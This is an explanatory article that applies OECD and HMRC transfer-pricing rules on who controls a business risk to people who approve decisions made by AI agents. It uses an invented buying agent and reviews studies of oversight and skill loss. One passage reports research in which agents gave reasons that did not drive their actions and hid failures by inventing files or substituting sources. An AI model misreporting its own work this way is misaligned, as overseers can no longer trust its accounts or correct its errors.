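# What counts as human control over risk when AI agents make business decisions

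## Why tax rules ask who controls a business risk

Control over risk is a concept in international tax law. When one company in a multinational group claims the profit from a risky venture, tax authorities ask whether that company was able to make the decisions about the risk and whether it did make them. A contract that assigns the risk to the company is not enough if the facts show that the company did not control the risk. A similar question now comes up outside tax, because businesses let AI agents set prices and assess insurance claims. An employee often approves the result, but it is not obvious how much that employee controls. The tax rules are a reasonable place to start because they are older than such agents and come with worked examples.

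### How a group divides its profit

A multinational group usually consists of many legally separate companies based in different countries. Each country taxes the companies in its jurisdiction on their own income, and no government taxes the group as a whole. The companies also trade with one another, and the prices they charge each other determine where the profit appears.

Suppose a factory in one country spends 40 euros making a pair of shoes and sells the pair to a sister company abroad, which sells it to a customer for 100, with no other costs. If the factory charges its sister company 50, the factory earns 10 and the sister company earns 50. If it charges 90, those profits are reversed. The group makes 60 before tax either way, so its owners have little reason to prefer one price unless the two countries tax profits at different rates.

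Transfer pricing is the body of rules for these internal prices. It is based on the arm's length principle, which requires group companies to deal with each other on the terms that independent companies would have agreed. If an unrelated factory would charge 65 for the same shoes, the tax authority can recalculate the profit as though the price had been 65. The standard text is the *Transfer Pricing Guidelines* of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD (2022) argues that the principle puts group companies and independent ones on a more equal footing, and that a shared standard helps countries avoid taxing the same profit twice.

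The arm's length principle works well for commodities and loans, where independent companies routinely make comparable deals. It works less well for highly specialised goods or unique technology, because the tax authority may find no comparable deal. Some critics would therefore replace the comparison with a formula that divides a group's worldwide profit among countries based on costs, assets, payroll and sales. OECD member countries reject this, chiefly because every major country would have to agree on the same formula. A tax authority using such a formula would not need to find out who took a risk, but one applying the arm's length principle does, because independent companies charge for taking risks.

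### Why profit follows risk

A firm that can have 5 million for certain will not usually swap it for a gamble that also averages 5 million. It wants a higher average to make up for the chance of a loss. This idea underlies the OECD's statement that, in the open market, a company that takes on more risk can usually expect a higher return, though it may not get one.

The OECD gives the sale of unpaid invoices as one example. To illustrate with invented figures, a business whose customers owe it 100 sells the debts to a specialist for 95 in cash. The seller gives up a little income and no longer bears the risk that the customers won't pay. The specialist expects to collect 98 on average and accepts that in a bad year it may collect much less. The OECD explains that both can be content with the bargain because the specialist is better at managing this risk. It knows how to judge debts and spread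 its exposure across many debtors.

Bargaining does not constrain contracts between companies in the same group, because their shared owners lose nothing when a contract moves a risk from one company to the other. For example, a group might plan to spend 100 million on a new product that is equally likely to bring in 180 million or only 80 million. The engineers and managers all work for an operating company in a country that taxes profit at 25 per cent. The group also owns a financing company, with plenty of money and one part-time director, in a country with no profit tax.

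The two companies sign a contract under which the financing company "assumes" the development risk, pays the operating company its costs plus 5 per cent, and keeps whatever the product earns.

| Profit in millions | Product succeeds | Product fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole group | 80 | −20 | 30 |
| Operating company | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Financing company | 75 | −25 | 25 |

The contract reduces the operating company's tax from an average of 7.5 million to 1.25 million, assuming that without it the company could set a loss against its other profits. The engineers still do the same work, and their managers still decide whether to continue or drop the product. Each part of the arrangement looks reasonable on its own, since an independent contractor with no stake in the outcome might well accept a small, certain fee, and an independent investor facing a possible loss of 25 million would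 want a high average return.

Tax officials call the financing company in such an arrangement a cash box. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, quotes the OECD's definition of a cash box as a shell company with few if any employees and little or no economic activity, set up to exploit low taxes. In a related example in the Guidelines, three companies divide the work. Company A owns a costly piece of equipment. Company B judged that the investment was worth making, specified the equipment and arranged for A to buy it. Company C finds the customers and negotiates with them. A contributes only the money, and did not assess whether supplying it was a good idea.

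The cash box's claim is weakest where it infers that it earned the profit because it bears the risk. HMRC, Britain's tax authority, addresses this inference in its *Transfer pricing operational guidance*. HMRC reads the Guidelines to mean that risk and the potential for profit go together, but that bearing a risk does not cause a profit. Somebody still has to choose the product and decide how to respond when sales are disappointing.

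### The reform of 2015

The OECD published its first report on transfer pricing in 1979, turned it into the Guidelines in 1995 and updated them in 2010. In the summary of its reform, the OECD (2015) conceded that the existing guidance, with its "perceived emphasis on contractual allocations" of functions, assets and risks, had proven vulnerable to manipulation. Corporate groups had moved risks by contract, sometimes without changing how the business ran. The OECD estimated that profit shifting of every kind cost governments between 100 and 240 billion dollars a year, or 4 to 10 per cent of the world's revenue from corporate income tax. The estimate did not give a separate figure for the shifting of risk.

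The OECD released the revised guidance on 5 October 2015 as part of a joint project with the G20 group of large economies, according to EY's *OECD releases final transfer-pricing guidance on risk and recognition* (2015). Its central change was to let companies' actual conduct override their contracts. If the company named in the contract cannot in fact control the risk, or could not afford the loss, the tax authority assigns the risk to a group company that can do both, and a cash box keeps no more than the return on a safe investment. *Developments in applying the TP risk allocation framework*, by Maini and Das of Deloitte, counts six paragraphs on the analysis of risk in the 2010 edition of the Guidelines and 51 in the 2017 edition, which incorporated the reform. The 2022 edition is still current. EY's *OECD releases Public Consultation Document on Transfer Pricing Guidelines revision*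 reports that the revision on which the OECD sought comments in 2026 concerns the chapter on services within groups.

The longer text sets out an analysis in six steps. In plain words, the tax authority or the company's adviser must:

1. Name the specific risks that matter economically to the deal.
2. Read the contracts to see which company takes on each risk.
3. Find out who in practice makes the decisions about each risk, who gains or loses by it, and who has the money to bear it.
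4. Compare the contract with those facts.
5. If the company named in the contract lacks control or money, assign the risk to one that has both.
6. Price the deal on that basis, and pay each company for its part in managing the risk.

The first step is to identify specific risks that are economically significant. HMRC explains economic significance with the example of a factory that might burn down and might also fail to win enough orders to pay for itself. The owner can insure against fire and keep nearly all of the factory's expected profit, so the fire risk, taken by itself, is not economically significant. The risk of too few orders is significant. The owner can hardly insure against it, because much of the business's profit comes from its willingness to face that uncertainty. A label such as "business risk" is too vague, because different people may control different parts of that risk.

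The contract can fail at the fourth step in two ways. First, the companies may not follow it. In one of the OECD's examples, a contract says that a European distributor bears all the exchange-rate risk on goods from an American manufacturer, but the manufacturer bills in euros for years and so takes the exchange-rate gains and losses itself. Second, the companies may follow the contract, but the company it names as bearing the risk has no control over that risk. The cash box is an example of this second failure, which resembles an employee signing off on what a machine has chosen.

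How well the reform has worked is disputed. Maini and Das describe disagreements about risk as a current source of litigation, especially where several companies each make some of the decisions. HMRC cautions that the guidance is long because risks are hard to identify, and that risk is no more important than the work a company does or the assets it uses.

### What AI agents now decide

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with software tools. A system that reads a customer's complaint, checks the order and issues a refund is an agent, but a chatbot that only answers a question about refunds is not. Definitions vary, and a 2026 OECD working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, compares the features they most often include. The important feature for control is that agents act on the world. Computer Weekly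 notes that they can update customer records or process payments without a person's direct involvement. A business can also use them to choose a supplier and place an order, or to grant a customer credit.

AI can make pricing decisions faster than a person can review them. *Your AI is already setting prices* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) describes a fashion platform whose AI made 17,000 pricing decisions a day. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need about 47 hours to check one day's decisions. Margins rose by 8 per cent in three weeks, but three months later sales had fallen by 40 per cent. The paper, written by two investors and a business-school professor, does not name the platform or show that the prices caused the fall, so it is weak evidence about how AI pricing affects sales.

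Insurance claims are a better documented case, though the documentation comes from the company itself. In July 2025 the insurer Allianz introduced a system of seven AI agents in Australia to handle claims for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows an imaginary customer who has lost food worth 250 Australian dollars. One agent plans the work and another monitors data security. A third checks her cover, a fourth checks the weather at her address, a fifth looks for signs of fraud and a sixth calculates the payment. The seventh summarises the others' decisions for an employee, who decides whether to pay. The process takes less than five minutes from the customer's claim to the employee's review.

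Allianz goes further in Germany, where it processed 49.7 per cent of its pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025, according to the company's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* (2026). The software reads the invoice, compares it with the policy and refers the case to a person only when the result is uncertain. This is closer to a fixed procedure than to an agent that plans its own steps, but no employee looks at almost half of the claims before the company pays.

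Human oversight covers any arrangement by which people monitor, approve, correct or stop an AI system in use. In the Australian system of 2025, it takes the form of approval, so the agents prepare a payment but an employee must agree before it is made. Monitoring lets the system act while people watch the results and step in when something looks wrong. Allianz also monitors its system, using dashboards that compare the AI's outputs with how claims turned out. A business can also set advance limits, which are rules, budgets and conditions for referral to a human that are fixed before the agent acts. Candelon and colleagues recommend a written "pricing constitution" that specifies which data an agent may use, how far prices may differ between customer groups and when a person must approve a change. Singapore's government combines approval with advance limits in its guidance for businesses.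 MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) explains that companies should restrict an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data from the start, and define checkpoints that require human approval.

Companies sometimes use the same label for these arrangements, although the employee's part in the decision may be quite different. Allianz uses "human in the loop" in both of its accounts. In 2025 it meant that professionals review and confirm every outcome. In 2026 it meant that designated people monitor the AI and can intervene, and in the passage on the Australian system, Allianz mentions referral to experienced staff only for claims that the AI might reject.

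The OECD devised its six steps to divide profit between companies, so applying them to an employee and a piece of software goes beyond that purpose. In *The Impact of AI Tools on Transfer Pricing and Value Creation* (2026), the tax consultants Starkov, Braukmann and colleagues ask how groups should allocate profit when the important functions of people are becoming "less human". For oversight, the question is who decided when an agent chooses and a person approves. The employee at the end of the Australian process receives a summary that one agent wrote about the choices of six others, and she has the authority to say no. The part-time director of the cash box has that authority too. The employee may know a great deal about claims and refuse the bad ones, or she may approve whatever she receives.

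## What control over risk means

The claims employee in Australia and the part-time director of the cash box both have the authority to refuse, but that authority alone does not give either of them control over a risk. Under paragraphs 1.61 to 1.76 of the OECD Guidelines, control depends on who is able to make certain decisions and does make them. Collier and Dykes (2025), in *The Functional Fallacy*, a long critique of the rules, describe the test as a search for human activity, chiefly decision-making about risk. To apply it, a tax authority looks at what each company's people do.

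### Two kinds of decision

In paragraph 1.61 the OECD divides risk management into three parts:

1. deciding whether to take on a risky opportunity, lay it off or decline it;
2. deciding whether and how to respond to the risks that come with the opportunity;
3. risk mitigation, which means taking measures that change how a risk turns out.

Under paragraph 1.65, control over risk consists of the first two.

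Suppose a wholesaler is considering ordering 100,000 umbrellas for the autumn. Choosing whether to order them, decline, or order them on condition that the manufacturer takes back whatever doesn't sell, which lays off the risk, belongs to the first part of control. If September is dry, the wholesaler might cut the price, cancel the second delivery or wait for rain, and choosing among those responses belongs to the second part. An agency that advertises the umbrellas is mitigating the risk, and the wholesaler can hire one without giving up control.

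Control over a risk does not include mitigating it, because a company can pay someone else to do that. The OECD's example is a contractor that monitors quality on a production line, following the specifications of the company that would bear the cost of a product recall. The contractor makes a recall less likely, but the company still controls the risk, provided it can set the contractor's objectives, judge the work and end the contract. A company can also control a risk without mitigating it. The OECD points out in paragraph 1.68 that a business may evaluate an uncertainty and decide to face it for the chance of profit. A wholesaler who considers a returns clause and rejects it has therefore made a decision about the risk, unlike one who never thought of the clause.

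Deciding and mitigating can be hard to tell apart. HMRC's *INTM485025*, the British tax manual's page on risk, describes a case in which a committee of senior employees controls the development of a product and leaves the daily management of outside research firms to a project team in another group company. If independent businesses commonly outsource that kind of management, the team is mitigating a risk and earns a routine fee. But if its management goes beyond what a business would normally outsource, the team may itself control a significant risk. Some mitigation is also part of the ordinary work. Engineers who develop a product on time and to specification reduce the risk that it fails, and the OECD treats their ordinary fee as payment for that too.

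The company must be capable of making each of the two kinds of decision and must actually make it. If capability were enough, several companies would often qualify, since a large group has experienced people in many places. Under the OECD's paragraph 1.93, if three companies in the group could have judged the umbrella order but only the one named in the contract did, that company controls the risk. Actually making the decision is not enough either, because a person can pick an option without understanding it. Capability therefore includes competence, understanding and information, and formally approving a choice that someone else has already made does not count as a decision.

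### Money, responsibility and influence

Control is easy to confuse with other relations to a risk, most obviously bearing the loss. Under the OECD Guidelines, a company "assumes" a risk when it takes the gains and losses from it, which the OECD distinguishes from managing the risk (paragraph 1.63). A salaried buyer may manage the umbrella risk all year and lose nothing if it never rains. A company's losses are therefore evidence that it assumed a risk, but not that it controlled the risk.

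Financial capacity is access to enough money to take on the risk, pay for mitigation and bear the loss. Under paragraph 1.64, a tax authority counts both the money the company has and what it could realistically raise if it were independent. HMRC goes a little further and assumes that capital would tend to move towards a company that can control significant risks well. Maini and Das read this to mean that a service company with little capital can still be allocated a risk that its own staff control. Supplying money does not give a company control over the risk. For example, if a sister company lends the wholesaler the money to buy the umbrellas, it may take on the risk that the wholesaler fails to repay, but not the risk that the umbrellas fail to sell.

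HMRC treats ultimate accountability as inconclusive when deciding who controls a risk. It accepts that, at a broad enough level, a group's board controls every risk to some degree, because it takes final responsibility for every decision in the group. If that were enough, every risk would belong to the parent company, so HMRC looks for the decision about the specific risk. A subsidiary may need a board's approval for a large development project and still control the project's risk. General policies set at the top do not usually count as decisions about a specific risk, although a board can set limits so narrow that little remains for anyone else to decide.

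A company can also control a risk whose outcome it cannot influence. The OECD gives the example of commodity prices in paragraph 1.67. A coffee importer has no power over the world price of coffee, but it controls its price risk if it decides whether to be in the coffee trade and how to respond when the price moves. Someone can also influence a risk without controlling it. A machine operator whose carelessness could force a recall has a lot of influence over the recall risk, but he does not decide whether the company should take that risk or how it should respond to it.

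### One risk at a time

A company may control one risk in a business but not another. A tax authority must therefore identify each economically significant risk "with specificity", as the OECD puts it, before asking who controls it.

The OECD defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on a business's objectives, which includes good surprises as well as bad ones. A risk's significance depends on the likelihood and size of the possible gains or losses. A new flavour of ice cream may cost little to introduce and do little harm if it fails, so a group can leave the choice to local managers. An innovative medical treatment may be a company's only product, so its failure could do much more harm.

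How significant a risk is depends as much on the business as on the type of risk. A distributor of heating oil sells the same product as its competitors at a price the market sets, so the credit terms it gets from its suppliers are crucial to its margin. HMRC observes that credit risk would be unimportant in many other transactions. For the OECD's toy retailer, the significant risk is in buying stock. The retailer makes most of its sales in the last two months of the year, and its buyers have to predict which toys will sell, and in what quantities, in markets with different tastes. If they negotiate exclusive rights to a toy, the retailer stands to gain or lose even more.

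How finely to divide the risks is partly a matter of judgement. HMRC considers too much detail as bad as too little, and is guided by how the group itself manages them. A seller of branded goods may manage the marketing of one major brand separately from the rest. A bank may have different procedures for large and small loans, and an oil company may separate exploration risks from drilling risks. The tax authority must analyse two significant risks separately if the group has different arrangements for controlling them, but may be able to analyse them together if the arrangements are largely the same.

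HMRC applies this reasoning to Covid-19. Few groups had controls for a pandemic, so treating the pandemic itself as a significant risk would probably divide up a group's business in a way its managers never did. Groups did have controls for lost sales and interrupted supplies, and the pandemic increased those risks.

Controlling one risk does not give a company control of the others bundled with it. If a company takes on several risks and controls only one, HMRC would leave that risk with the company and consider reallocating the rest. For instance, a company whose two managers understand advertising but not engineering might keep the risk that customers dislike a new product and lose the risk that the product doesn't work. HMRC's reliance on the group's own arrangements keeps the analysis close to how the business operates, but has the drawback of giving groups some scope to shape the result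 by reorganising who manages what.

### The OECD's three examples

In the OECD's first example (paragraph 1.83), Company A wants to develop a product and hires Company B, a specialist in the same group, to do part of the research. The contract assigns the development risk to A. A decided to hire a specialist, chose B, and set the type of research, the objectives and the budget. B reports at agreed milestones, and each time A assesses the progress and decides whether to keep investing. B does the daily research but lacks the capability to evaluate the development risk. A therefore controls that risk, and it takes the profit if the product succeeds and the loss if it fails. B controls a smaller risk of its own, the risk that it will do the research badly.

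The OECD then changes the contract to give the development risk to B, while everyone goes on doing the same work. B still cannot evaluate the risk and makes no decisions about it, so the tax authority allocates the risk to A despite the contract.

The second example, in paragraph 1.84, is about a factory. Company B builds and equips the plant, trains the workers and schedules production. Company A supplies the designs, buys the components and decides how many units B makes. The significant risks are that the plant will stand partly idle and that supplies will fail, and A controls both. B has fixed costs to recover but no say over how many units it can spread them across. For tax purposes, A therefore bears the cost of under-use, including any closure costs, even though B built the factory. In a variation, components arrive late and A leaves B to absorb the cost, although the contract puts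 that risk on A. B has then borne a loss from a risk it does not control, and the tax authority has to correct the allocation.

In the third example, in paragraph 1.85, Company A supplied only the money for the costly equipment. The equipment carries two significant risks, each controlled by a different company. Company B controls the investment risk because it judged the investment. Company C controls the risk of too little demand because it decides how to use the equipment and deals with the customers. A has the financial capacity to bear its losses, but it lacks the capability to judge even whether lending the money was a good idea. Like the cash box, it is entitled to no more than a risk-free return. If the equipment is unexpectedly destroyed, the loss goes to whichever companies control the investment risk and can afford the loss, and they still owe A its return.

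In these examples, one company clearly makes the decisions about each risk, which is seldom true in a large group. Maini and Das describe a media company whose head office sets the strategy and the overall budget for programmes. Local offices choose the individual titles, because they know their audiences, and head office gives final approval. Local staff make more of the decisions, but head office makes the largest ones, and both affect whether the programmes find an audience.

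When several companies control a risk, paragraph 1.94 of the Guidelines leaves it with the company that assumed it by contract, provided that company meets the definition of control and can afford the loss. It doesn't have to control the risk more than the others do. Relative control matters only if that company fails the test. Under paragraph 1.98, the risk then goes to the company or companies with the most control among those able to bear it. HMRC finds no explicit minimum amount of control in the Guidelines. The other companies that helped control the risk are still entitled to payment, which may include a share of the profit or loss.

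This explains why Collier and Dykes call the rules a corroboration test for contracts. The tax authority starts with the company that the contract names and checks whether the decisions support the contract. If they don't, the OECD requires the authority to work out the real terms of the deal from the companies' conduct. Collier and Dykes complain that the OECD does not explain how to get from a record of decisions to a set of rights and obligations. An authority that knows who chose a research project still knows little about how long the research contract lasts or how much notice either side must give.

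An English case shows how hard it can be to infer contract terms from conduct. Baird, a clothing manufacturer, had supplied the retailer Marks and Spencer for many years without a contract setting out a long-term commitment, and it sued when the retailer dropped it. Baird lost in 2001, partly because the court could not derive product specifications, prices and volumes from how the two companies had behaved. Collier and Dykes report that tax authorities commonly skip inferring such terms and divide the profit according to what each company's people contributed. Dykes is a partner at PwC, which advises companies on tax, and the article is sceptical of the authorities throughout. The gap is still real, but it concerns what each company should earn once the authority knows who made the decisions. Whether an employee controls what an AI agent does can be determined without resolving it.

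### PrincipalCo and its buying agent

PrincipalCo is an invented company with two employees. It buys 40 million euros' worth of kitchen appliances a year from outside manufacturers and sells them to shops. An AI agent does the buying. It forecasts demand, compares suppliers and prepares the orders. A team at ServiceCo, a company in the same group but based in another country, configures and monitors the agent, and PrincipalCo pays ServiceCo its costs plus 5 per cent. One of PrincipalCo's two employees, a manager, approves the orders before they go out. Under the contract between the companies, PrincipalCo bears the stock risk and keeps whatever profit is left.

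The OECD's examples involve no such agent, so the analysis here extends the tax rules to a new kind of case. The closest case in current tax guidance is the offshore procurement hub, a company abroad that charges the rest of its group for help with buying. HMRC's *Indicators of transfer pricing policy design risk* has a section on these hubs. According to S&W's *Transfer pricing risks*, an advisory firm's summary of HMRC's December 2025 changes, one warning sign is that the contract gives the hub the choice of suppliers or authority over prices, but people elsewhere make those decisions. Another is that the hub does little more than process orders and invoices but earns far more than a routine service provider would. PrincipalCo is not a hub in this sense because it buys on its own account, but HMRC's questions about who picks the suppliers and who has authority over prices fit it well.

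"Stock risk" is too vague a label for the test. It covers at least three risks, shown here with invented losses:

| Risk | A bad outcome | Decisions that make up control |
|---|---|---|
| Unsold stock | A tenth of the year's purchases sells for half its cost, a loss of 2 million euros | Which appliances to order and how many; whether to cut prices, cancel orders or wait when sales slow down |
| Price | Manufacturers charge 1 per cent more, which adds 400,000 euros to the year's costs | Whether to buy now or later; whether to fix prices in advance |
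| Supplier failure | A manufacturer goes bankrupt while holding a deposit of 300,000 euros | Which manufacturers to use and how much to pay them in advance; whether to switch when deliveries slip |

The three risks may not all be economically significant. If PrincipalCo could insure its deposits cheaply and find other manufacturers at short notice, supplier failure would be like the destruction of the factory in HMRC's example, which the owner can insure against. The risk of unsold stock is closer to the toy retailer's risk, because PrincipalCo's profit depends on guessing what shops will want.

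For each significant risk, a tax authority would need to establish:

- who decided that PrincipalCo should take the risk, and who decides how much money it commits to stock;
- who chose the agent, gave it its objective and can change its settings, and whether ServiceCo's team needs permission to do so;
- what the manager knows about kitchen appliances, what information she receives with an order and how long she spends on it;
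- how often she changes or refuses an order, and what happens when she does;
- who notices that an appliance isn't selling or that a manufacturer is in trouble, and who decides what to do about it;
- which company absorbed the losses in earlier years, whatever the contract provided;
- whether PrincipalCo could pay for a bad year with its own money or with money it could realistically borrow.

The second item may matter more as companies rely more on AI. Maini and Das (2024), writing about technology and media groups, suggest that control over risk may become concentrated in decisions to invest in, develop and use AI systems. PrincipalCo, ServiceCo or the group's parent might make those decisions. The size of ServiceCo's fee is a separate matter, covered by the Guidelines' chapter on services within groups. The OECD aims to finish revising that chapter by 2027, according to Bloomberg Tax's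 *OECD Aims to Finalize New Intragroup Services Guidance by 2027* (2026).

Because the contract names PrincipalCo, the company keeps a given risk if its people meet the definition of control for that risk and it can afford the loss. This is true even if ServiceCo's team also exercises control.

It is harder to decide whether to analyse the three risks separately. Each order combines a product, a price and a manufacturer, and passes through the same agent to the same manager. This looks like the common arrangement that lets HMRC treat risks as a bundle. But the responses to these risks may differ. The manager might personally decide when to mark down unsold toasters, while only ServiceCo's team can stop the agent from ordering from a manufacturer in difficulty. The tax authority would then have to examine unsold stock and supplier failure separately, and could find that PrincipalCo controls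 only one of them.

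## Decision capability: what the human must know and be able to do

PrincipalCo keeps a risk only if its own people are capable of making the decisions about it, and in daily buying that means one manager. Under paragraph 1.66 of the OECD Guidelines, a decision-maker needs competence and experience in the area of the particular risk, an understanding of how the decision will affect the business, and access to the relevant information. HMRC adds the practical capacity to use them, which mostly means time. Applying these requirements to a manager who relies on an AI agent again extends the tax rules. The research on oversight comes from software, medicine and aviation, and does not address tax.

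### Competence in the particular risk

A senior employee is not necessarily competent to control a particular risk. In one version of HMRC's development committee example, Company A owns the intellectual property being developed, but its only representative on the committee is a senior marketing executive with no experience of such development. HMRC thinks he may be unable to control the risk that the development fails at all. His seat on the committee does not by itself make Company A a decision-maker. He may still understand the separate risks of selling the finished product.

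Suppose PrincipalCo's manager spent ten years buying kitchen appliances for a chain of shops. She can probably see that 4,000 air fryers are too many for February. If she is an accountant instead, she can check that the order adds up and that PrincipalCo can pay for it, but she can judge the risk of unsold stock no better than the marketing executive can. ServiceCo's team knows how the agent works but may know nothing about air fryers. Even general retail experience may not be enough. The OECD's toy retailer, for example, needs expertise in each local market.

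The manager must be able to make decisions about the risk, but she does not have to be able to do the agent's work. In the OECD's first example, Company A controls the development risk although a specialist does the daily research. By the same reasoning, the manager need not know how to forecast demand for hundreds of products. She does need to do more than spot mistakes, because control also includes deciding whether PrincipalCo should cut the price or wait when unsold air fryers pile up. A manager who can tell that an order is too large, but not what a sensible order would be, can still decline it but will be of little use in that later decision.

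Shen and Tamkin (2026) make a similar distinction between doing and judging in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, their research on programmers. They separate writing code from reading it, finding errors in it and understanding the concepts behind it. They expect the details of writing code to matter less as AI does more of it, but regard the other skills as necessary for supervising the AI.

A diligent reviewer who lacks those skills is still not capable. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who oversee software agents. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line and thought the lines "looked legit", but admitted to not being able to judge Go code. By the OECD's standard, the developer had the information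 and took the time, but lacked the competence.

### What an order does to the business

Suppose the agent prepares 300 orders a day on 250 working days a year. PrincipalCo's 40 million euros of purchases are then split into 75,000 orders averaging about 530 euros each. If the shops won't want a tenth of each order, the average order is about 53 euros too large, which no reviewer is likely to notice. Over a year the excess comes to 4 million euros, enough to cause the 2 million euro loss on unsold stock assumed earlier.

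A manager who judges each order separately could therefore find nothing wrong with any of them and still not understand how her approvals affect the business. The OECD expects a decision-maker to understand the foreseeable gains and losses, which here depend on totals. She would need to know how many weeks of sales are already in the warehouse and how much money PrincipalCo has tied up in each product. She would also need some idea of the risks of ordering too little, because cutting every order by a tenth may leave the shops without toasters in December. If only ServiceCo's team sees the totals, no one else can understand the risk of unsold stock.

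### When the information comes from the agent

A decision-maker may have someone else gather information for her, but the OECD requires her to have the authority to specify what she needs and to obtain it. As with outsourced mitigation, she must be able to choose who does the work, direct it and end the arrangement. She must also assess whether the people she relies on have gathered the right information and analysed it adequately.

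In the OECD's example in paragraph 1.69, Company A has its products made by Company B and hires Company C to check the quality of production. A specifies what C should look for, and C reports directly to A, so A does not depend on B to report its own mistakes. At PrincipalCo, the agent both chooses the order and writes the account that the manager uses to judge that choice.

Such accounts can be wrong without the reader being able to tell. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave reasons that had not driven their actions, or hid failures by inventing files or substituting other sources. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10 per cent of the time, and sounded so confident that the developer couldn't tell when. Yet several other developers they interviewed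 treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it went on to do.

Omissions are probably a more common problem for a buyer. The agent might report that it expects to sell 4,000 air fryers and has found the lowest of three prices. The manager will not learn from this that a one-off promotion raised last year's sales, or that a fourth manufacturer is cheaper.

The manager can rely on the agent for information and still be capable, since the OECD lets decision-makers rely on others. Her capability depends on whether she can decide what the agent reports and check some of it against sources outside the agent, such as the shops' own sales figures, a count of the warehouse or a manufacturer's price list. She may lack the authority to decide what it reports. If she wants last year's sales shown beside each forecast and ServiceCo's team can refuse, she cannot specify her own information.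 One developer in the interview study was in a similar position. Another team had installed the agent and had probably chosen the underlying model, and the developer just used the result.

A second agent could check the first, but this check is less independent than it seems. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the answer more when they agreed. Agreement is good evidence if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but if both read the same faulty sales data, they may agree on the same wrong order.

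### Twenty-four seconds an order

HMRC considers time when it assesses competence. It asks whether one director can realistically be said to control a group's strategic development programmes if that would mean making complex decisions with little time to gather and assess information. The question can arise even when the director knows the business well.

PrincipalCo's manager has two hours a day to review 300 orders, or 24 seconds for each. In that time she can read the product, quantity and price. Suppose a proper check takes four minutes, because she has to look up the stock, compare the forecast with past sales and consider the manufacturer's record. Checking all 300 orders would then take 20 hours, so in two hours she can check only 30. A tax authority could calculate this from the order log and her calendar before interviewing anyone.

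The company could give her fewer, larger decisions. If the agent grouped the orders into 12 product lines, she would have ten minutes for each, and she would see totals that she can't see from individual orders. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of batch review. It would help her decide how many air fryers to buy, but it would be less useful for noticing that one small manufacturer is about to fail.

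She could also check only the 30 largest orders. For the remaining 270, PrincipalCo's control would depend on whatever limits it had set in advance. The manager can easily set and verify a rule based on size, but if the agent selects the orders it rates as doubtful, she again depends on it to detect its own mistakes.

### How overseeing automation wears down skill

A manager can meet all these requirements when the agent is new and fail some of them a few years later. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Automation leaves the abnormal cases to a human operator but takes over the routine work that kept the operator able to handle them. As the automation improves, the operator becomes less prepared for its failures.

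Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that a person who hands work to an agent has fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider alternatives, and gradually stops following what is happening. People who start a job with an agent already in place may never acquire the skill. They also suggest that developers could make the problem worse by training agents on users' approvals. Tired users approve summaries that are confident and easy to skim, so the agents would learn to produce more of them.

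Their position paper presents the training problem as a risk, not as something already observed. Much of its evidence is about older automation and chatbots. For agents, it relies heavily on users' own reports and on the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues. Passi co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent.

Dhanorkar and colleagues, all then at Microsoft, held their interviews in July and August 2025. Each lasted about an hour. Most of the 17 developers had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 worked at the researchers' own company. They described overseeing agents in four ways:

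- setting instructions and restrictions before the agent starts;
- planning the task together with the agent;
- watching the agent while it works;
- reviewing the result afterwards.

The developers rarely watched an agent at work. They talked most about reviewing, which they found hard because they had not written the code. One said they had only a "very surface level" understanding of the agent's code and had needed quite some time even to change a font size. Another complained of having to review everything again whenever the agent fixed something, because the fix might have changed other parts too.

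Many coped by taking shortcuts. Besides trusting the agent's plan, they took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent most where they knew least. One developer instead read and approved every line, because colleagues' decisions relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked.

In the interviews, experienced people described how they oversee agents, mostly on fairly small tasks. The interviews did not measure how many errors got through. Difficulty reviewing an agent's code is also not evidence that a programmer's skill has declined, since programmers find a colleague's code harder to review than their own. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes between reviewers who have lost track of the situation, those who defer to the machine (automation bias) and those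 whose competence has deteriorated. The developers gave plenty of examples of losing track and deferring. To find out whether competence deteriorates, researchers have to test people without the AI.

People who check an AI's work may also lose confidence in their own judgement. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, a 2026 study of AI in clinical work, a physicist reported always checking the AI but sometimes doubting themselves when they disagreed with it. If PrincipalCo's manager starts to doubt herself in the same way, she may recognise a bad order and still let it through.

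### What happens when researchers take the AI away

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues randomly gave some participants a chatbot for 12 fraction problems, while the others worked alone. They then removed the chatbot without warning and gave both groups three more problems. The chatbot group solved 57 per cent of these and the other group 74 per cent. Part of this gap may have come from the screening, because weak participants could pass it by copying the chatbot's answers. In a second experiment, which prevented this and had 585 participants, the gap narrowed, with the chatbot group solving 71 per cent and the other group 77 per cent.

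The chatbot group had practised less and, in the first experiment, skipped more of the final problems. These differences probably explain their results better than adults forgetting how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour. How they used the chatbot also seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had worked alone. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so these groups may have differed in other ways.

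Shen and Tamkin tested a skill closer to oversight. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on reading code, finding errors and understanding concepts. The assisted group scored 17 per cent lower and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The researchers identified six ways of using the assistant, with average quiz scores from 24 to 86 per cent. In the three highest-scoring ways, which each averaged at least 65 per cent, programmers made a real mental effort, for example by asking for explanations.

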